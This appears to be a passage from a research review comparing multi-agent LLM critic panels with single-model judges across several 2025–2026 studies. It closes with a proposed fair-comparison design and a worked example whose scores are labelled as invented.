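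Authors and AI judges disagreed even more sharply about human reviews. Havranek and Irsova found that most authors who remembered their journal's referee report ranked it above all three AI reports, and none ranked it last. When three AI judges ranked the reports separately, they nearly always put the human one last. The authors may have rated the human report too highly, since they knew where it came from and had probably already used its advice. Even so, a few close calls are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

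Using Gemini as the only judge would have led to the conclusion that the extra tokens were worthwhile. If Gemini's judgments consistently favored something the authors did not value, testing more papers would only have increased confidence in a wrong conclusion about the authors' preferences.

### DIAGPaper and the value of a rebuttal

*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to panels. In its system, one agent reads a paper and draws up questions suited to it, such as whether the results include error bars. For each question, a separate reviewer agent looks for weaknesses. An "author" agent then challenges every weakness, using evidence from the paper, for up to three rounds. The system drops weaknesses that don't hold up and ranks the rest by severity. For one paper on antibodies, 12 reviewers raised 36 weaknesses, and the system kept 14.

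The main test compared the surviving weaknesses with those in human reviews. It used F1, which here combines the share of a system's comments that match human comments with the share of human comments the system covers. The table gives results for a large collection of conference reviews and for a smaller set of review comments that senior reviewers marked as valid.

| System | Design | F1, conference reviews | F1, valid comments |
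|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain single model | 47.4 | 46.2 |
| Reviewer2 | Single agent, several stages | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| AgentReview | Several agents | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| MARG | Several agents | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| DIAGPaper | Several agents and rebuttal | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| DIAGPaper without the author agent | Several agents | – | 45.2 |

DIAGPaper had the highest scores, but the other two multi-agent systems did worse than plain GPT-4o. DIAGPaper also did worse than GPT-4o without its author agent, so most of its advantage seems to come from challenging the comments and discarding weak ones rather than from having many reviewers. A single model could write the comments and then check each one in a second call, but the table doesn't include that baseline.

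Matching human reviews is also an imperfect measure, because a correct comment that no human made counts as a miss. Zou and colleagues had three senior PhD students check 50 comments that matched no human review, drawn from DIAGPaper and four other systems. The students judged 88.9% of DIAGPaper's comments valid, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's and 62.5% of MARG's. But Reviewer2, a single agent, also reached 88.9%. If the 50 comments were split evenly, each system had about ten, so DIAGPaper and GPT-4o differed by about two comments.

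DIAGPaper's comments were more specific than any other system's, but were often too demanding. The students considered 67.8% of them realistic to address, compared with 85.7% of GPT-4o's. Of the DIAGPaper comments they rejected, 71.4% were plausible but too strict, such as requests for large new experiments outside the paper's scope. A simulated engineer reviewing a £300,000 project could make the same mistake by requesting five years of field data.

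### A different benchmark, a different ranking

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tested its own version of DIAGPaper on the harder task of finding limitations that a paper's authors had not admitted. The reference list contained 1,905 limitations of 414 papers, taken from peer reviews and from later papers that criticised them. A language model checked which of each system's comments matched the list.

| Method | Coverage by the first ten comments | Share of comments that matched |
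|---|---|---|
| Plain single model | 18.6% | 14.4% |
| DIAGPaper, rebuilt | 14.5% | 11.7% |
| One sceptical reviewer that reasons in steps | 32.6% | 22.5% |
| Tree-of-Concerns without its final review | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Tree-of-Concerns | 36.1% | 40.3% |

DIAGPaper came last on this test, behind even the plain model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because its designers aimed to match ordinary reviews, which often repeat limitations the authors have already admitted. But the result shows how much a system's ranking depends on how the benchmark scores critiques.

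Changing a single model's instructions raised coverage from 18.6% to 32.6%. The full system, with five sceptics working separately and an advocate defending the paper, added only 3.5 points. It had a larger effect on the share of comments that matched, which again suggests that filtering explains the gain.

The final review in Tree-of-Concerns resembles a one-prompt panel. A single call considers each surviving comment from the viewpoints of all five sceptics, then keeps, merges, reclassifies, downgrades or rejects it. Adding this step raised the share of matching comments from 34.6% to 40.3%. This shows that separate critics and a simulated panel can work together, but the experiment did not test a one-prompt panel that writes the comments itself.

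### Fewer comments, better revisions?

In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) judged critiques by the revisions that resulted. Two AI writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each drafted 40 papers and then revised them using feedback from different reviewers. Judges compared the revised papers without rating the comments.

The multi-agent reviewer used six GLM-5.2 agents with different roles, including an academic expert and an industry manager. They reviewed each draft separately, criticised one another's comments, revised their own and voted, and then a chair wrote the final report. The main baseline was the same model as a plain single reviewer. The six agents also searched papers, patents, policy documents and code, which may account for some of the difference.

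Three AI models compared the revised papers in both orders to reduce position bias. One PhD researcher and two graduate students compared papers from a sample of six. The table shows which feedback led to the better paper overall.

| Writing system | Judge | Single model | Tie | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| ARIS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
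| ARIS | Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| ARIS | Three people | 11.1% | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| PaperOrchestra | Qwen3.8-Max | 17.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |

With ARIS, two of the three AI judges favoured the single model and the third was evenly split, while the people strongly favoured the panel. The reverse happened with the economists, where the people preferred the single model and Gemini preferred a panel. Researchers therefore can't correct AI judges' ratings simply by subtracting a fixed preference for multi-agent work. The AI judges also disagreed with one another. Two AI reviewing systems that served as extra judges favoured the panel with ARIS and rated the panel and the single model about even with PaperOrchestra.

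The human result is also weak evidence, because it covers only six papers. Three people judged each paper, and 14 of their 18 verdicts favoured the panel while 2 favoured the single model. Chance-corrected agreement among the three was only 0.087, though this may be partly because most verdicts favoured the panel.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the panel gave only about four comments per paper, compared with 15 to 18 from the single model. Discussion does not seem to explain the smaller number. When they removed it, the number of comments barely changed (4.4 to 4.5 per paper), probably because the chair was told to make between three and six suggestions, a limit that a single model could also follow.

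Removing the discussion also had little effect on quality. Without it, the AI judges preferred the revision to the first draft 0 to 7.5 percentage points less often, or at most three papers in 40.

The panel's feedback improved drafts more reliably than the single model's. With ARIS, the three AI judges preferred the revised version for 92.5% to 97.5% of the papers after the panel's feedback and for 75% to 90% after the single model's. These percentages show how often a paper improved, not by how much, so they don't necessarily contradict the table. A long list of comments might produce larger improvements in some papers and none in others.

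### Critics for research ideas

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested critics at an earlier stage of research, the search for ideas. GPT-4o-mini proposed ideas on seven AI topics and revised them after receiving criticism. In the baseline, the same model criticised and revised its own ideas once, which made it a stronger baseline than a single call. Only GPT-4 judged quality, and no people took part.

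GPT-4 ranked proposals from the baseline and each alternative together. If the two were equally good, the alternative's share of the top ten would be 0.50. With two, three and four separate critics, the share was 0.42, 0.41 and 0.44, so extra critics did not improve the best ideas and may have made them worse. Three rounds of criticism and revision by one model reached 0.52. Giving the critic a speciality, such as physics, produced the highest share, 0.55, but over seven topics that is about 38 of 70 proposals, a lead that could easily be chance.

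Criticism more clearly increased the variety of ideas. The share that were not near-duplicates rose from 0.69 with no criticism to 0.77 with one round of self-criticism, 0.80 with three critics and 0.86 with four rounds by one model. Ueda and colleagues conclude that more varied critics make proposals more feasible, but GPT-4 judged which proposal was better overall, so its scores do not separate feasibility from other qualities. The study provides stronger evidence for repeating criticism than for adding critics.

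### How much can the differences explain?

| Study | Who judged | Single-model baseline | Length | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havranek and Irsova | Authors of the papers | Plain report | Equal | Frontier model | Single model better |
| Zou and colleagues | Match with human reviews, plus three PhD students | Plain report | Panel's list ranked and cut | GPT-4o and older open models | Panel better |
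| Zhou and colleagues | AI judges, plus three people | Plain report | Panel much shorter | GLM-5.2 | AI judges split, people favoured panel |
| Ueda and colleagues | GPT-4 | Self-criticism and revision | Not fixed | GPT-4o-mini | Little difference in quality |

Changing the judge can reverse the result, as it did for the economics reports when nothing else changed. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because human judges preferred the single model in one study and the panel in another. Their tasks also differed, since the economists rated advice on papers they knew intimately, while the students compared finished papers that an AI had written and revised.

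Length probably matters too, but in different ways in different studies. MARG produced more good comments than a single agent partly because it wrote far more comments overall, and equal length would remove that advantage. The panel in *Discuss More, Comment Less* wrote much less than its rival, so its success with human raters may come from brevity. An equal length limit would have made the single model brief too.

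Older models may gain more from a second pass because they make more mistakes. DIAGPaper's method raised three open models' scores on the conference reviews from about 42 or 43 to at least 47.2, roughly the level of GPT-4o alone. A frontier model in 2026 may catch many of those mistakes in its first pass. But GLM-5.2 is also recent, and human raters still preferred papers revised with its panel's feedback, so model age is at best part of the explanation.

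A multi-agent system can win largely because the single agent it is compared with is weak. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent answers to 120 health questions that each contained two to four requests. All four AI judges favoured the multi-agent answers, and two people preferred them in 66.7% and 68.3% of comparisons. However, the single agent could handle only one type of request per question, so it lacked about two-thirds of the specialist agents that the questions needed and could hardly have won.

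The economics experiment is the best evidence on usefulness because it held the critiques' length constant and asked the intended readers to judge them. The studies that favour panels provide stronger evidence for checking comments than for adding critics. None of the four studies compared separate critics with one model simulating the same experts, so their results provide little evidence about a one-prompt panel.

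### Would the same comments come back?

These experiments also don't show whether a system would raise the same problems on a second run. Simple arithmetic shows why critics and filters could have opposite effects on this consistency.

Suppose one call mentions the battery problem on 60% of runs. Two runs agree about whether to mention it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If three critics each find the problem independently at that same rate, at least one mentions it on 93.6% of runs (1 − 0.4³). Two runs then agree 88% of the time. If a filter wrongly removes the comment one time in ten, the comment appears on 84% of runs and agreement drops to 73%.

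The filter is still worth using if it removes enough false comments, which become more common as critics are added, just as false vetoes do. If each critic invents a missing permit on 10% of runs, at least one of three independent critics would report it on 27%, and a filter that catches four out of five such mistakes would reduce that to about 5%. Adding critics would help less if they share blind spots.

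## How should a fair comparison be run?

Suppose a vendor shows a foundation that three critics with a discussion round match past funding decisions more often than a plain single judge. The critics made six model calls for each proposal, while the judge made one. The critics also had expert roles and read one another's reports, and the vendor tested each system only once. The gain could come from the extra calls, the roles, the discussion or luck.

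Many published comparisons have similar problems. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) ran seven workflows three times each on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1. It states that it compares complete workflows, so its results can't show what the number of agents or any single component contributed.

Most of the evidence on fairer comparisons comes from problem solving, where an answer is right or wrong. It is about accuracy rather than whether scores repeat, but the same design flaws would distort a test of critics.

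### What happens when budgets are equal

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods, including the one by Chan's team, on nine benchmarks with four models. Each method made about six model calls per question.

The result depended on the baseline. In 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o mini, the debates beat a single model that answered directly. But when the single model reasoned step by step, each debate method did significantly better in at most 14% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The method by Chan's team did better in 11% and worse in 28%. Each condition had only three runs, so some small real gains may have counted as ties.

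Zhang's team also sampled several step-by-step answers from one model and took a majority vote, which uses extra calls without any discussion. With GPT-4o mini, this method had the highest accuracy on five of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible, and it used extra tokens more effectively than the debates did.

A fair comparison needs to test a mixed-model panel against its best member alone, as well as against the average of its members. Debates improved when each reply came at random from either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The best mixed debate averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, while the two models reasoning alone averaged 72.5%. However, GPT-4o mini alone averaged 77.0%, based on the scores in the paper.

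Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled token use more closely by limiting thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. A single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while each of five multi-agent designs had to divide it across several calls. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

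| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Debate | Several answers, with a judge choosing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. The single agent led at 1,000 tokens, but its lead almost disappeared at 10,000. A comparison at a single token budget could therefore be misleading.

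Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

In practice, a model may use a long or messy context badly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a team working in steps beat the single agent. The inequality also has limited relevance when all the critics read the full proposal, since only a coordinator that sees just their reports depends on messages. It doesn't concern consistency either, because a coordinator that always received the same useless report could give the same score every time.

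Giving both systems the same token limit doesn't guarantee that they use the same number of tokens, either. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent's visible reasoning averaged 217 to 286 tokens and the team's averaged 483 to 565, depending on which system got the question right. A fair test should record how many tokens each system used.

The question is unsettled even for problem solving. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about how best to use computation.

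*SLMJury* (2026) compared mixed-model panels with plain single judges on problems with known answers. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time by majority vote, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, but voting took three times as many calls. Every debate scored between 0.69% and 3.29% below its strongest member working alone.

### What coordination costs

Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, worked out when a team of agents costs less than one call to a strong model. Let α be the team's total output divided by the single call's, f the share of that output written by a cheaper model, and r the cheaper model's price divided by the strong model's. If output makes up most of the cost, the team's cost relative to the single call is:

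α × (1 − f + f·r)

Suppose three critics each write as much as a plain judge, so α is 3, and the cheaper model costs a fifth as much. With two critics on the cheaper model, the panel costs 3 × (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2), or 1.4 times as much as the judge. With all three on it, the panel costs 0.6 times as much. The break-even share is:

(α − 1) ÷ (α × (1 − r)) = 2 ÷ 2.4 = 83%

Zettl and Gosmar then measured these costs on 135 programming tasks. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer, all running on Claude Opus 5.5, cost about 3.2 times as much and took about 3.2 times as long as one call, but solved no more tasks. Each handoff between them took only about 7 milliseconds, so nearly all the extra cost came from the additional text.

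Even with the planner and the reviewer moved to the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, the team cost 27% more than the single call and solved 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks. A fuller version of the formula, which includes input, had predicted a cost only 2% higher. The prediction was too low because Haiku wrote more than Opus had in the same roles. The foundation should therefore measure costs with the models it plans to use, and it should include input because each critic has to read the whole proposal.

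A comparison could also underrate the critic agents if their prompts are written less carefully than the single model's. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each puzzle between two agents and compared them with one agent that had the whole puzzle. The pairs did worse, but adding instructions to stick to stated facts, ask for missing ones, combine both halves and recheck the answer recovered about 38% of the loss.

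### How large a difference can chance produce?

In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured the differences between systems that should perform the same. They call this the noise floor.

The agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero, tried 100 customer-service tasks twice each. After a failed attempt, the program saved the agent's last few actions as warnings for the next attempt. One set-up ignored the warnings, another ("pull") put a summary of them in the agent's instructions, and a third ("intercept") inserted a warning whenever the agent repeated a failed action. The first attempt had no warnings, so the three set-ups should have performed equally well on it.

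In the first batch, however, pull succeeded where intercept failed on 27 tasks, and the reverse happened on 9. This 18-point lead was statistically significant even after correction for three comparisons (p = 0.012), but when the researchers repeated the whole batch, pull was 3 points behind. The two set-ups whose requests were most clearly equivalent differed by 10 points in one batch and 0 in the other, and by 5 points when the batches were pooled (95% interval −2 to 12).

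On the second attempt, when the warnings could have helped, all three set-ups succeeded on 54% of tasks in the first batch.

Seven of ten published gains from multi-agent designs were smaller than 12 points, the top of that interval. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy stress that this doesn't disprove those gains, because the studies reporting them used other tasks and models. The floor was close to zero in a smaller test on airline tasks. They estimate that both systems would need to attempt the same 249 tasks to detect a real 10-point gain on their benchmark, and 1,003 tasks to detect a 5-point gain.

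Noise differs between judges too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four models as single judges ten times each at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped on reruns, depending on the judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns and more than one judge model. The foundation would have to measure rerun noise for its own model and proposals, and repeat the test on a second model before drawing a general conclusion.

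### Seven set-ups that change one thing at a time

The following design separates the possible causes of a difference. Every set-up uses the chemist, the engineer and the accountant, and all but the last run on one model.

| Set-up | Calls per score | Compare it with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 1 | – | – |
| One-prompt panel | 1 | Plain judge | Simulated experts |
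| Averaged panel: the one-prompt panel run three times | 3 | One-prompt panel | Averaging repeated runs |
| Separate critics, averaged by a program | 3 | Averaged panel | Giving each expert its own call |
| The same critics with a coordinator model | 4 | Separate critics | Replacing the average with a model's verdict |
| The same critics with one discussion round, then averaged | 6 | Separate critics | Discussion |
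| Critics on three different models, averaged | 3 | Separate critics | Mixing models |

The decisive comparison is between the averaged panel and the separate critics. Both use the same experts, model and number of calls, so the main difference is whether the experts share an answer. Proposition 1 doesn't cover a panel written in one answer, so it can't settle this comparison in advance. The program should average the individual experts' scores in both set-ups and ignore any joint verdict from the one-prompt panel. Otherwise the set-ups would also differ in how they combine scores.

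Equal numbers of calls cost the same only if the calls are equally long. Zettl and Gosmar give prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a call with an 8,000-token proposal and a limit of 600 output tokens, including any reasoning, costs up to 4.4 cents, and three calls cost up to 13.2 cents. But the three experts in a one-prompt panel share the 600 output tokens, so each has only 200, while a separate critic has all 600.

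The foundation could instead let the panel write 1,800 tokens. Each panel call would then cost 6.8 cents, so two calls would cost 13.6 cents, about the same as three separate critics.

The choice matters because it changes how many opinions go into the average. As before, let ρ be the correlation between the experts' random errors within one answer, and suppose each expert is as noisy as the plain judge, with a variance of 0.2. The noise variances are:

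Three separate critics: 0.2 ÷ 3

Three short panel runs: (0.2 ÷ 9) × (1 + 2ρ)

Two long panel runs: (0.2 ÷ 6) × (1 + 2ρ)

With three short runs, the panel is steadier for any ρ below 1, unless shorter verdicts are noisier. With two long runs, it is steadier only if ρ is below 0.5. The foundation should test the version it would use, or both if it can afford to.

### A worked example with invented scores

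**All the scores and results in this example are invented.** They show how to do the calculations, not which set-up is better.

The foundation takes 40 past proposals and runs every set-up ten times on each, with short panel answers. It can reuse some calls, because the first answer in each averaged panel also serves as that run's one-prompt panel, and the coordinator and the discussion both start from the separate critics' reports. That leaves 14 calls per proposal per run, or 5,600 calls. At 4.4 cents per call, they would cost about $250, plus a little for the reports that critics read during discussion.

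Zettl and Gosmar ran their experiment in rounds, each covering every task once under every set-up, in random order. That way, a change in the provider's service couldn't affect only one set-up. The foundation could do the same, with five rounds in one week and five in the next.

The ICC is calculated as in the earlier example with three runs. With ten runs, the plain judge's 40 averages have a variance of 0.62. Subtracting the leftover noise, 0.20 ÷ 10, gives an item variance of 0.60, so the ICC is again 0.75.

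*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) leaves this subtraction out of its formula for the variance between tasks. The omission makes little difference in most of the paper's experiments, which used 64 runs per question. But with three runs of a judge whose true ICC is 0.14, it would raise the estimate to about 0.33.

| Set-up (invented results) | Noise variance | Item variance | ICC |
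|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.75 |
| One-prompt panel | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.80 |
| Averaged panel | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.92 |
| Separate critics | 0.067 | 0.600 | 0.90 |
| With a coordinator | 0.120 | 0.600 | 0.83 |
| With discussion | 0.088 | 0.600 | 0.87 |
| With mixed models | 0.067 | 0.500 | 0.88 |

The mixed-model panel has a lower ICC than the separate critics because its average scores differ less from one proposal to another, not because it is noisier.

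The set-ups make different numbers of calls, so the table can't be read as a ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula helps correct for this. Averaging three calls to the plain judge would give an ICC of 0.90, the same as the separate critics, so the expert roles would have added nothing to consistency. The discussion uses six calls, and six separate critics, two in each role, would reach about 0.95. The discussion's 0.87 is further below that than it is below 0.90.

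The averaged panel's ICC is 0.02 higher than that of the separate critics. To see how much this difference depends on which proposals were used, a program draws 40 proposals at random from the original 40, allowing repeats and keeping all the scores for each one drawn. It then recalculates both ICCs and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval that might run from −0.02 to 0.06.

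The program must draw whole proposals, not individual scores. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using 16 models that each tried 99 programming problems five times. Treating all the runs as independent made the intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been.

**Finding the noise floor.** The foundation next compares the separate critics' ICC across the two weeks. It might be 0.89 in the first week and 0.91 in the second, a gap as large as the averaged panel's lead. Each week has only five runs, so the weekly gap will typically be about 1.4 times as large as the gap between two sets of ten runs. For a better estimate, the foundation could repeat all ten runs of the two decisive set-ups, which would take 2,400 more calls and cost about $105.

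A fair comparison with five runs in each of two weeks can also check whether the service changed between the weeks. The ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If splitting them by week gives a larger gap between the groups than nearly all the other splits, the provider may have changed something.

From these invented results, the foundation could conclude that the separate critics are unlikely to be ahead by more than 0.02, but not which set-up is more consistent. That would be enough reason to keep the one-prompt panel if the foundation had decided beforehand that only a difference of 0.05 or more would matter. It should also choose its decisive comparison beforehand, because with six independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 26%.

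If the result is still too uncertain, adding proposals usually helps more than adding runs. Spreading the same 400 scores per set-up over 100 proposals, with four runs each, would make the interval for an ICC near 0.90 about 30% narrower.

### Checking that the steadier scores are any good

A set-up could win this test by overlooking problems, so the foundation should also run the planted-flaw check on perhaps ten of the proposals. If only the engineer notices that the batteries die after two weeks and lowers its score from 4 to 2, the average of the three critics falls by just 0.67 points. The individual scores are worth recording because they show whether the engineer found the flaw or all three critics became slightly harsher.

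A small set of human ratings gives a rough check on validity. Three experts could independently score 20 of the proposals before seeing the models' reports. With 20 proposals, a correlation of 0.50 between a set-up's scores and the experts' has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. This is precise enough to identify a set-up whose scores have little relation to expert opinion, but not to choose between two similar set-ups.

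Averaging will probably improve the ICC much more than it improves agreement with the experts. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged ten times whether each answer was correct. Because a model tended to repeat its mistakes on the same answers, its ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.
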